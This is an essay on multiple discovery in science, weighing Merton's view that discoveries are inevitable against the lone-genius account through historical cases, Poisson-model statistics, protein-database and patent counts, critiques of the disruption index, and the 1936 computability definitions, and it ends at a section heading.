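# Multiple discovery and the lone-genius account of conceptual breakthroughs

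## Two accounts of discovery, and what counts as the same discovery

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery. The textbook examples are Newton and Leibniz on the calculus, Priestley and Scheele on oxygen, and Darwin and Wallace on natural selection. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the subject its vocabulary in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He called such a discovery a multiple, and a discovery that appears only once in the record a singleton. The discoverers need not be contemporaries, so a theorem that someone proves again centuries later, without knowing of the first proof, is also a multiple.

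Disputes over credit have kept the subject alive, but the more interesting question is when an idea would have come if its discoverer had never lived. The lone-genius account holds that a great breakthrough depends on one exceptional mind, without which the world would have waited a very long time, perhaps for ever. The opposing account holds that a discovery comes when a field has the concepts, the tools and the problem in hand, and that if one person misses it, another will soon find it. Most of the serious argument is about delays somewhere between a year and for ever.

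### From Galton to Merton

The English polymath Francis Galton, in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), gave the lone-genius account a statistical basis. He set out to show that natural ability passes from parent to child much as bodily features do, and that high reputation is a fairly accurate test of it. He counted how often the relatives of eminent judges, statesmen, commanders, writers and men of science were eminent too, and found that the rate was far higher than in the general population. He dismissed the idea that talent goes to waste for lack of opportunity. Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* quotes a passage in which Galton describes a world full of unsolved difficulties and ready to acclaim anyone who can solve them.

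Galton was writing about heredity, not the timing of discoveries, but his picture implies an answer to the counterfactual question. If problems are always available and the ability to solve them is scarce, then without the able man a problem stays unsolved until someone equally able comes along. Pearson, Galton's disciple and biographer, tells of an educationalist who asked him why London's schools, after sifting millions of children, had not yet found a single Darwin, Newton or Milton. Pearson answered that centuries of selection had already drawn nearly all such talent out of the population those schools served. He did not consider that the schools might have found no new Darwin or Newton because natural selection and universal gravitation had already been discovered.

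The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) argued in *The Superorganic* that ability was plentiful and that what varied was whether a civilisation had reached the point where a given problem could be solved, whereas Galton had thought ability scarce and problems plentiful. Kroeber agreed with Galton that mental ability is partly heritable and that inventors are unusually able, but he denied that this explains the course of knowledge. In a large enough population, ability of every grade appears at a regular rate, so it cannot explain why a discovery came in one decade and not in another. Athens changed enormously between 550 and 450 BC, while the inherited make-up of the Athenians can hardly have changed at all. A hundred Aristotles among cave-dwellers, he wrote, would have done less for science than a dozen plodders in the twentieth century.

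Kroeber's test case was Darwin, who kept natural selection to himself for twenty years until Wallace sent him the same idea. Kroeber imagined that Wallace had died at sea among the Malay islands, and that Darwin had hesitated a few years more and then died too. He thought it absurd to suggest that biology would still stand where Lamarck left it. He took Wallace's closeness behind Darwin as proof that others were close behind Wallace. He also cited many parallel cases. Bell and Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other, and Cailletet and Pictet both liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas followed with a list of some 150 cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?"

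Kroeber's reasoning has a weakness. A pair of discoverers gives a fair idea of how long the world would have waited without the first of them, but a much poorer idea of how long it would have waited without both. That a third and fourth man were close behind Wallace is a reasonable conjecture, but still a conjecture. Popular versions of the argument tend to skip this problem. In *The 'lone genius' myth is wrong and it's holding back your business*, Muthukrishna (2026) moves in a few lines from Wallace to the claim that someone else would have found natural selection without Darwin or Wallace, and then to the claim that today's AI executives are replaceable. The article is a commentary for managers that recommends the product of a company he advises, and its evidence consists of two famous pairs of discoverers.

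### Merton's argument

Merton wanted a theory where his predecessors had a list. He had noticed that the idea of multiples was itself a multiple. Comte, Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had all hit on it, and Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, complained that people kept rediscovering it without ever taking it further. Taken together, his two papers make an argument that one can set out like this:

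1. Scientists who never meet still draw on the same stock of knowledge and respond to much the same social and intellectual pressures.
2. Once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators have turned to a problem, its solution becomes virtually inevitable.
3. If that is right, independent duplication should be common, and the history of science contains thousands of instances.
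4. Many discoveries that look like singletons are forestalled multiples: the first publication stopped other people who were on their way to the same result.
5. So all discoveries are in principle multiples, and the true singleton is the residual case that needs a special explanation.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, since without it the argument covers only the discoveries that visibly happened twice. This premise is also the hardest to check. Merton had two sorts of evidence for it. One concerns Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, who left many of his findings unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* relates from Merton's 1961 paper that other people later made the same discoveries. This comes close to a natural experiment, because Cavendish's unpublished results could not forestall anyone else's work. But it is a single case,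 and Cavendish worked on problems that occupied many of the best chemists and physicists in Europe.

The other evidence is how scientists behave. They conceal early work, rush into print and fight over who was first, as people would if they expected a rival to make the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among the more plausible of Merton's arguments. Merton's rule of thumb was that a biography that says its subject cared nothing for priority will describe a priority dispute a few pages later. Harvey Cushing, for example, called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to such matters, but some twenty pages later Halsted claims in a letter to have anticipated a colleague's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. This behaviour is good evidence that scientists expect their rivals to succeed, but weaker evidence that the rivals would have done so. It also comes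 mostly from scientists who knew they had competitors, and a discovery that answers a question nobody else was asking leaves no evidence of this kind.

The fifth step has a further problem. If defenders of the thesis can call any singleton a forestalled multiple, no possible record would count against the thesis. Each use of the label therefore needs evidence, such as a draft, a lecture, a letter, or a rival's half-finished programme.

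Merton accepted that genius exists, and his account of discovery takes something from both the heroic theory and the social one. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes his complaint about three centuries of "mock battle" between the two. If a scientific genius's discoveries had remained unknown, Merton argued, other scientists would eventually have made them, but it would have taken a whole crowd. The genius is the "functional equivalent" of a considerable array of lesser talents. His evidence was that undeniably great scientists were involved in many different multiple discoveries. On this view, losing a genius would delay progress on many problems, but no discovery would be lost for good. The compromise is attractive, but it treats a life's work as a sum of separate items. Twenty papers by different people, each reporting one of Newton's discoveries,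 would not by themselves have amounted to the *Principia*.

Merton was also more careful about inevitability than his reputation suggests. He pointed out that the historical record usually omits people who worked on a problem and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem before a solution within a given time becomes likely. He was mainly criticizing research funders of his day, who worried about "wasteful duplication". He warned that if a funder supports only one grant on a problem, the discovery may be far from inevitable. A second discovery is also useful after the first, because scientists can overlook a finding and are more likely to notice it if it is announced twice.

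Whitty describes a conjecture that was a multiple discovery but whose proof was a singleton. In 1977 Fiorini and Wilson made a conjecture about the colouring of certain graphs, and Fisk made the same conjecture at about the same time. The proof came only in 1998, in Thomas Fowler's doctoral thesis. Whitty thinks a second, simultaneous proof was very unlikely, since the proof relied on difficult techniques that only a small, well-coordinated group had mastered.

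### What can be said for the lone genius

The best defence came within months of Kroeber's essay, from two fellow anthropologists, Alexander Goldenweiser and Edward Sapir. *Responses to "The Superorganic"* (2013) reprints their replies. Goldenweiser argued from probability that an invention is likely when the necessary knowledge exists and many people are working on the problem, and nearly certain when enough people are. But an exceptional person may make the same invention when the odds are very low. From the culture's standpoint this is an accident, and it may have larger consequences than the expected discovery would have had later.

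He and Merton disagree about how likely everyone else is to make an exceptional person's discovery. If n people work independently on a problem and each has a chance p of solving it within a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a hundred, ten people have just under a 10 per cent chance, and three hundred have about 95 per cent. Someone with a one in two chance is as likely to succeed as about 69 of these ordinary workers together, which illustrates Merton's functional equivalence with invented numbers. If p for ordinary workers is instead one in a hundred thousand, it takes about 69,000 of them to match the exceptional person, more than most fields have ever contained. Both accounts fit the formula, and a list of multiples cannot settle how small p is for the discoveries missing from the list.

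Sapir objected to Kroeber's choice of examples. Kroeber had drawn them from inventions and scientific theories, where a strong determinism is easiest to defend because the objective world is fixed and guides the development of knowledge. Sapir thought the individual would have been far harder to eliminate if Kroeber had used religion, philosophy or art. Conceptual breakthroughs sit somewhere between the two. A theorem follows from its premises no matter who proves it, but the world less firmly fixes which definitions to adopt and which question to treat as central, and a different founder might have chosen otherwise. The lone-genius account is probably stronger as an explanation of the shape a field takes than of the arrival of any particular result.

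### Three tests for a multiple

The opening sentence of Merton's 1963 paper refers to "similar" discoveries, and much depends on what "similar" means. It helps to ask whether the discoveries were the same, whether they were made independently, and how far apart in time they were made.

Two people can make the same discovery by reaching the same result (one formula or theorem) or the same framework (the whole set of concepts that gives the result its meaning). They do so independently if neither took the discovery, or a decisive part of it, from the other. They may still have a shared inheritance, which on Merton's account is what produces multiples. Whitty describes cases with very different degrees of contact. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence important in number theory, appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713, and specialists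 who have looked for a channel between the two believe there was none. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson, however, were at the same institution and in close contact when they proved the theorem named after Wedderburn.

A person's counterfactual contribution to a discovery is how much earlier it came than it would have without them. The interval between the discoveries in a multiple puts an upper bound on the first discoverer's contribution. If someone else independently made the same discovery five years later, the first discoverer brought it forward by five years at most. This bound holds only if the two discoveries were really the same and the second person did not rely on the first, so the interval means little until those two questions are answered.

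The conservation of energy is the classic warning against assuming that people credited with the same discovery all found the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas listed it as a single discovery with five claimants. In "Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery" (1959), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn examined the writings of twelve. Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz announced a general principle between 1842 and 1847. Four others, including Sadi Carnot, had concluded that heat and work convert into each other at a fixed rate. The remaining four, including Faraday and Liebig, described electricity, heat, motion and other phenomena as forms of one underlying "force". Mayer, a physician, started from the heat of the body, and Joule from the efficiency of electric motors. Those who read one another often failed to recognise a common idea. In the passage that Whitty quotes,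 Kuhn declines to call this simultaneous discovery and instead describes the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others soon assembled the theory.

Of the three tests, the case does well on time and fairly well on independence, although Helmholtz knew some of Joule's work. It mostly fails on sameness, because only a few of the twelve share a result, a figure for the mechanical equivalent of heat, and hardly any share a framework. Kuhn still explained the cluster by what the men had in common, such as the new laboratory processes that turned one kind of effect into another and the widespread concern with engines. He did not take their differences as support for the lone-genius account. The episode is good evidence that conditions favored discovery, but it does little to show that several people found the same thing.

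The economist Don Patinkin later proposed a stricter rule. After examining claims that Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*, he argued in "Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message" (1983) that a writer should get credit for a discovery only if it belongs to the central message of the work, which is what the author announces, repeats and builds on. Stray remarks that later readers pick out because they already know the discovery don't count. Keynes's central message, as Patinkin read him, was that changes in total output bring saving and investment into balance, so that an economy can settle at high unemployment. Patinkin concluded that this was not the central message of either Kalecki or the Swedish economists. The rule has merit, since an idea that its own author left in a footnote did not affect that author's research or anyone else's.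 But scholars can disagree about what a book's central message is, as Kalecki's admirers do with Patinkin, and a strict reader can describe each message in so much detail that almost no two discoveries count as the same.

Theoretical computer science offers a cleaner case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. One such problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In 1971 Stephen Cook, at Toronto, proved that a quick method for satisfiability would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. Cook showed how to write the run of a checking program as one large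 formula, with variables for the contents of the machine's memory at each step. The formula can be satisfied exactly when some proposed solution passes the check. In Moscow, Leonid Levin, a recent student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, found a result that Whitty describes as roughly equivalent, and published it in 1973.

The two papers differ slightly in subject. Cook wrote about yes-or-no questions and the difficulty of proving theorems, Levin about search problems, which require producing the solution itself. But the main point of both papers is the universality of certain problems, so they pass even Patinkin's rule, and they nearly share a framework as well as a result. Cook and Levin worked on opposite sides of the Cold War and published two years apart. Whitty observes that Jack Edmonds, who was at Waterloo, seventy miles from Cook, would or could have found the result, and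 that the same might be said of Cook's former Berkeley colleague Richard Karp. But he warns against stopping at "the time was ripe", because the routes to the theorem went through such different fields: optimisation in both countries, the theory of algorithms at Harvard, and Kolmogorov's work on complexity in Moscow.

Gregor Mendel is the hardest example. In 1866 he published his experiments on crossing peas, reporting a ratio of three plants showing the dominant trait to one showing the recessive. The paper had little effect until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak announced similar findings within weeks of one another. Kroeber, who made this his main example, wrote that Mendelian heredity dates from 1900 because it could have been discovered only then. That cannot be right as it stands, since Mendel had found his ratios in the 1860s with garden peas and arithmetic.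 But he lacked a body of readers with a question that they could use the ratios to answer.

Historians have long disputed whether Mendel found in 1866 what the others found in 1900. Müller-Wille (2018), in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity*, treats Mendel's paper as the standard example of a discovery whose production and reception were separated, and sorts historians by whether they think Mendel was ahead of his time. Those who doubt it place him among the plant hybridists, who wanted to know whether crossing could give rise to new species. His readers in 1900 were looking for a mechanism of inheritance to repair the theory of evolution. According to *Imagining a World Without Mendel* (2024), a review of two recent books on the subject, Mendel had no laws of segregation and independent assortment, and Thomas Hunt Morgan later recast his work as the two laws now found in textbooks.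 The results of 1866 and 1900 look the same, but their frameworks probably differed. The independence of the 1900 discoveries is also doubtful, because historians still argue over how much the men of 1900 had worked out before they read Mendel.

Mendel did not give biology a lead of 34 years, because his paper lay almost unused. Had he never written it, the science of the 1880s would have looked much as it did. If he was ahead of his time, it was because his discovery was premature, meaning that it was correct but his contemporaries could not connect it to what they already accepted. The same thing happens in mathematics. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about permutation groups in 1979, and Whitty reports that most of it was already in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. Mathematicians had passed over Jordan's result, perhaps because it was of little use until the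 classification of the finite simple groups.

### Why alignment researchers study such cases

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them. Some alignment researchers believe the field cannot yet state its own problem properly, because words such as "agent", "goal" and "optimisation" become unclear when examined closely. They use the term "deconfusion" for research that aims to replace muddled concepts with ones people can reason about without contradicting themselves. The term is most closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private. These researchers take as their models four episodes in which a loose everyday notion was given an exact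 mathematical form. Mechanical procedure became computability in 1936, and information became a measurable quantity in 1948. In the 1960s the complexity of an object was defined as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and around 1990 researchers began to calculate cause and effect using graphs. The important result in each episode was a framework, so a second person who had only the formula would not have made the same discovery. The energy pioneers did not share a framework in this sense, though Cook and Levin nearly did.

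## How often discoveries are made more than once

Estimates of the share of discoveries made more than once range from about two in ten thousand, for American patents, to more than four in ten, in a well-known statistical model. Much of the difference comes from what each method leaves out. Historians' lists omit discoveries made only once, and modern databases usually miss rivals who gave up when someone else published.

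### The historical lists

Ogburn and Thomas collected their 148 cases mainly from published histories of the sciences. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples from 1600 to 1950 for his 1961 paper and sorted them by number of discoverers. There were 179 doublets (two discoverers), 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets, 6 quintuplets, 8 sextuplets, one case with seven discoverers and two with nine. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton built the largest historical collection. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that his collection contains 1,434 multiples from 1350 to 1990 and took a decade of manual searching.

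These lists cannot show how common multiples are, because their compilers looked for multiples and did not record discoveries made only once. The 264 cases could be a large share of a thousand discoveries or a negligible share of a million. In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the modern research, the economist Matt Clancy concludes that such lists prove only that multiples are possible. The lists also lean towards famous discoveries, because historians have searched the archives for rival claimants to the calculus but not for rival claimants to the findings of the average paper.

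The number of claimants also depends on how strict the compiler is, as it did for the pioneers of energy conservation. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys the mathematics of critical phenomena in fields from biology to power grids. Critical phenomena are abrupt changes, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a certain temperature. Between six and twelve of those fields arrived at the mathematics independently, depending on how strictly one defines independence. The neuroscientists in the count, for instance, had cited Per Bak, a physicist who worked on the same kind of problem.

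### What chance would produce

In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price interpreted lists of multiple discoveries statistically. He imagined a tree with a thousand apples and a thousand blindfolded men, each of whom grasps an apple at random. Several men will grasp the same apple in some cases, and some apples will be left untouched. The apples stand for possible discoveries and the men's hands for successful attempts.

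The Poisson distribution describes this situation. If successes fall at random on a large number of equally attractive possible discoveries, and μ is the average number of successes for each, then the chance that exactly k people make a given discovery is

P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

When there are as many hands as apples, μ is 1. Then 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have two or more. Multiples are therefore about 42 per cent of the discoveries that somebody makes. Simonton developed the same model from 1978 onwards, as a rival to explanations based on genius and on the spirit of the times. Its predictions are very close to Merton's counts for discoveries with up to four discoverers.

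| Independent discoverers | Poisson model, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | no record |
| One | 368 | left out |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

The match is awkward for Merton's argument that frequent multiples show discoveries to be inevitable. Multiples are common on Price's tree, yet more than a third of the apples remain unpicked at the end. People trying their luck independently would be expected to produce many multiples even if no particular discovery were bound to come. The state of knowledge still determines which apples are within reach, but not which of them anyone will pick.

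Merton asked in 1963 how much duplication of effort is best, and left the question open. The model also estimates the trade-off involved. Doubling the average number of times each possible discovery is made from 1 to 2 cuts the share that nobody makes from 37 to 14 per cent, and raising it to 3 cuts the share to 5 per cent. Multiples rise from 42 per cent of all successful discoveries to 69 and then 84 per cent. If the model is roughly right, a field with hardly any duplication is missing most of the discoveries it could make.

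We can infer much less about how common multiples are, because that depends on the first two rows of the table, for which the historical lists have no figures. If the average, μ, were 0.2 instead of 1, nobody would make 82 per cent of the possible discoveries, and only about 10 per cent of the rest would be multiples. We can try to estimate the average from the other rows, because in the model the ratio of triplets to doublets equals μ/3. Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets then give an average of about 0.85. But this assumes that historians notice doublets as reliably as triplets, and that all discoveries are equally easy to make. Computer simulations in which researchers hear of one another's successes and failures produce the same proportions of doublets and triplets as the simple model, but different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody makes.

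The model gives too few discoveries in the last row, those with six or more discoverers. For a thousand apples it gives fewer than one, while Merton counted eleven. Even the Poisson curve that best fits his 264 cases, with a higher average of about 1.4, gives only two.

### Counts from whole fields

A better estimate needs a field where researchers record every discovery, including those that another team published first. Structural biology comes close. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins and other large molecules from how their crystals scatter X-rays, and they customarily deposit the finished model in the Protein Data Bank, where it typically stays confidential until the paper appears. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the deposits from 1999 to 2017 to find teams that had worked on the same or closely related proteins without knowing each other's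 results. Clancy reports that they counted 2.9 per cent of proteins as multiples.

The design does well on all three tests, since the database shows what each team solved and when, and confidentiality makes copying unlikely. It has two limits. A team that drops its project after seeing a rival's paper deposits nothing, so the database misses forestalled multiples, and the true rate of parallel work must be higher than 2.9 per cent. Structural biologists also choose from known targets and largely agree on what a solution looks like. Someone trying to define computation or information has no known targets to choose from, which probably makes duplication rarer and certainly makes it harder to recognise.

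Other methods give similar rates. In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences. Sixty-three per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 per cent said that it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that the average project was half finished, and so doubles the 1.2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent per project. That rate is consistent with the career figure, because over about forty projects it would give a scientist a 63 per cent chance of being beaten at least once. Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for technical terms that entered the literature of evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. Of 3,488 such terms, 197 (5.6 per cent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers may have had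 the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is plausible here too.

Michaël Bikard (2020) set out to collect many twin discoveries for study, not to measure how often they occur. He reasoned that when authors repeatedly cite the same two papers together in the same parentheses, they are probably treating them as one finding. His algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The two papers in a pair tend to have similar texts and close dates, and journals often printed them back to back, which is one way editors acknowledge simultaneous discovery. Dividing the number of pairs by PubMed's 29.3 million papers gives about 0.04 per cent, but this is not a good estimate of how often discoveries are made twice, because the algorithm can find a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers with available full text cite both.

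Citation methods can also count one team's discovery twice. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) trained a model on the citation network of the American Physical Society's journals and used it to find pairs of papers from the same year that later researchers used in the most similar way. They checked by hand the 80 candidate papers with more than 300 citations. In 34 of them, the authors mentioned an independent rival. Another 30 belonged to pairs by the same authors, who had split one discovery across two papers.

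Patents give the lowest figures. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, and the patent office settled competing claims to the same invention through a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) had data on 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by about 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02 per cent. That surely understates duplication, since an inventor who learned of a rival's patent in time had no reason to apply. Over a longer period reinvention looks more common. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, about 14 per cent were later used to reject someone else's application as not new. Clancy estimates that at most 8 per cent were close enough to count as reinvention within a decade, and some of those later applicants may have been imitators.

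These counts don't refute Merton, because they rarely include forestalled multiples. But if every author had several rivals close to the same result, far more than 2 or 3 per cent of projects should end in near-ties. The claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples therefore has little support for ordinary papers.

### The disruption index

Li and colleagues wanted to test Merton's claim on breakthroughs across all of science, which meant finding multiples without reading the papers. They used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised for patents in 2017 and which Wu and two other colleagues applied to scientific papers in 2019. The index sorts later papers by what they cite. N_i is the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references. N_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_k the number that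 cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that later authors tend to cite the paper without citing the earlier work it references. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with its references and 100 cite only the references, D is 40/180, or about 0.22. Li and colleagues report the same score for Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers.

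Li and colleagues take D to measure whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as the light bulb displaced the candle. That reference typically receives about 40 per cent of all citations to the paper's reference list, so the paper competes mainly with it. They reason that papers displacing the same reference do the same job and therefore form a multiple. They grouped 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020, each with D above 0.2 and at least a hundred citations, by their most-cited reference. Large groups were uncommon but far more frequent than expected under a Poisson distribution. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

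The grouping does not establish this, because two papers can displace the same work with quite different contributions. One of their examples is John Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games, which displaced von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. By their rule, any other successful paper that displaced that book is a twin of Nash's paper, whether its subject is voting, bargaining or the measurement of utility. Li and colleagues point out that highly disruptive papers share a field label with their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent for papers paired at random. But most papers share a field with their main source, so papers that displaced nothing would have been a more useful comparison. Sharing a field as broad as molecular biology is also weak evidence that two papers made the same discovery.

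Their treatment of Turing and the logician Alonzo Church shows the difficulty. In the main text they treat the two as siblings, because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness results. But in a figure, and in an example they gave to the language model that classified the papers, they treat Church as the source that Turing displaced. The passages concern two different 1936 papers by Church, but both belong to a single line of work. If Church was Turing's source, the two men were predecessor and successor rather than independent discoverers. Citation counts can't determine which description is right, because they don't show what either man knew while he was working.

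The discovery of the double helix also fails the test of independence. Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent proposers of the structure, alongside James Watson and Francis Crick, because both pairs rejected an earlier model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model.

The long tail in the citation data also has a simpler explanation. A few works are cited extremely often, and each is the most-cited reference in many papers. Grouping papers by their most-cited reference would therefore produce a long tail even if no two papers in a group contained the same discovery.

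Another of the index's faults directly affects multiples. When twin papers cite each other, any later paper that cites both counts as citing a paper together with one of its references, and the score falls sharply. Kim and colleagues calculated the effect for the J/psi particle, which two teams announced on the same day in November 1974. Without the mutual citations the two papers would have scored 0.085 and 0.80, but with them they score −0.11 and −0.64. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass falls from 0.28 to −0.27 because it cites the paper in which François Englert and Robert Brout had independently reached the same mechanism. The Englert and Brout paper scores 0.15. All four papers fall below Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.2, so a study designed to find multiples would have left out two of the best-documented ones in modern physics.

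The score may also depend on how many references a paper has. In a study of some 47 million publications, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) found that the average score drops steeply as the reference list grows to about thirty items, then levels off near zero. The same pattern appeared in randomly shuffled citation networks, where no real disruption remains. Each additional reference is one more item that a later author might also cite. Missing data can raise the score, since papers with very few recorded references tend to get inflated scores, according to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025). Li and colleagues exclude papers with no references, but a fixed threshold applied to 120 years of literature probably still favours papers with short or incomplete lists.

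Using 9.4 million journal articles, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the index shows no consistent trend with the length of the list among papers with the same number of authors. The disagreement remains open. Li and colleagues' own defence is weaker. They show that the length of the list makes no difference to the index among papers that match on two other quantities, but those quantities approximately determine the index, so the test could hardly have failed.

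Lin and colleagues also defend negative scores, which 107 of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers receive. They argue that great work often consolidates an earlier advance instead of displacing it. Their main example is a 1995 paper that reported a sodium Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which very cold atoms behave as a single quantum object. It scores −0.55, largely because later authors cite it together with a paper from the same year that reported a rubidium condensate. Consolidation may be a fair description of the sodium paper, but a second success soon after the first can then look like the opposite of a breakthrough, which makes the index a poor way to find multiple discoveries.

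Other critics doubt that the index measures innovation at all. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reanalysed data from a study of scientists' ages and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5 and 56 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent for China. They suspect that the index reflects citing habits, such as a preference for local over international references. They also show that a paper can score 0.33 based on just three later papers, though Li and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a hundred citations.

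In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested eight versions of the disruption index on 10.7 million papers, measuring how often a paper associated with a major scientific honour outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one. With the standard index, it did so 47 per cent of the time on average, slightly worse than chance, compared with 95 per cent for a plain citation count. They caution that honours are given more for importance than for disruptiveness, and that their sets of honoured papers were small. The result is strong evidence against using the index to pick out breakthroughs, and weaker evidence against Li and colleagues' narrower use of it to detect displacement.

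### Why some problems have many solvers

The long tail also appears in data that don't use the disruption index. Merton's list includes eleven cases with six or more discoverers. Li and colleagues found the same shape in his list, in Simonton's, and in 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank, identified by the similarity of the proteins. They present this as evidence against Merton's mathematics, but the Poisson model was Price's and Simonton's. The historical lists may exaggerate the tail because famous discoveries attract claimants, but this is much less of a problem for the protein data. In Hill and Stein's main data, the busiest cluster of similar proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster.

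One would expect a long tail if many more people pursue some possible discoveries than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 problems in a field attract an average of 0.1 successful attempts each, and another 100 attract an average of 3. Within each group, the successful attempts fall at random, as on Price's tree. About eight discoveries will then have six or more discoverers, whereas the same total effort spread evenly over all thousand problems would produce practically none. Multiples will make up 84 per cent of the discoveries in the popular group and 5 per cent in the other. Nineteen out of twenty multiples will come from the popular problems, so a historian who collected only multiples could easily conclude that scientists duplicate almost everything.

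Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using facts that scientists could know before starting work, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More teams worked on proteins with higher predicted citations. In a related analysis, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over the next five years, against 17 for the rest. Clancy infers that a discovery which looks important in advance probably has several potential discoverers. Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are most at risk of going unmade for a long time, because few people are trying to make them.

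## Computability, 1936

In 1936 the mathematicians Alonzo Church at Princeton, Alan Turing at Cambridge and Emil Post at City College in New York each published a precise definition of what it means to work something out by following rules. All three were responding to the same problem, and their definitions cover exactly the same functions.

### Hilbert's problem and Gödel's tools

First-order logic is a formal language built on "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", and it can express most mathematical axioms and theorems. The Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem") is the problem of finding a general method for telling whether any given formula of this logic is provable. Soare, in *Computability and Recursion*, traces it to David Hilbert's lectures of the early 1920s. Hilbert considered it the fundamental problem of mathematical logic. Truth tables provide such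 a method for the simpler logic that has only "and", "or" and "not", because they try every combination of true and false. With "for all", there may be infinitely many cases to try.

A positive answer would have required only a working method, not a theory of calculation, but a negative answer had to rule out every possible method, including those nobody had thought of. That required an exact definition of a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes a method informally as a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper can follow to a result in finitely many steps, without insight or ingenuity. Nobody in 1930 could say precisely what the ban on insight and ingenuity excluded.

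Kurt Gödel's incompleteness paper of 1931 made a positive answer look less likely. He proved that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic has sentences that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing (1936) explained the connection in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. If every formula or its negation were provable, a machine could list all the proofs until it reached a proof of the given formula or its negation, which would give Hilbert the method he wanted.

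The paper also supplied two tools. Gödel coded formulas and proofs as whole numbers, which turned questions about proofs into questions about arithmetic. He also made heavy use of what logicians now call primitive recursive functions, whose values one calculates in order, each from the one before:

f(0) = a, f(n + 1) = g(n, f(n))

Here g is a function already defined in the same way. Logicians already knew this class was too small, because Wilhelm Ackermann had published a function in 1928 that anyone could calculate but that was not in it.

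Gödel's paper reached Princeton and Cambridge through lectures. Kleene (1981) recalls in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that John von Neumann spoke about it at Princeton in the autumn of 1931, while Kleene was taking Church's course on logic. At Cambridge, Turing heard Max Newman lecture on it in the spring of 1935. The paper fits well with what Whitty calls an "unlocking idea", an advance that sets off several independent discoveries.

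### The Princeton definitions

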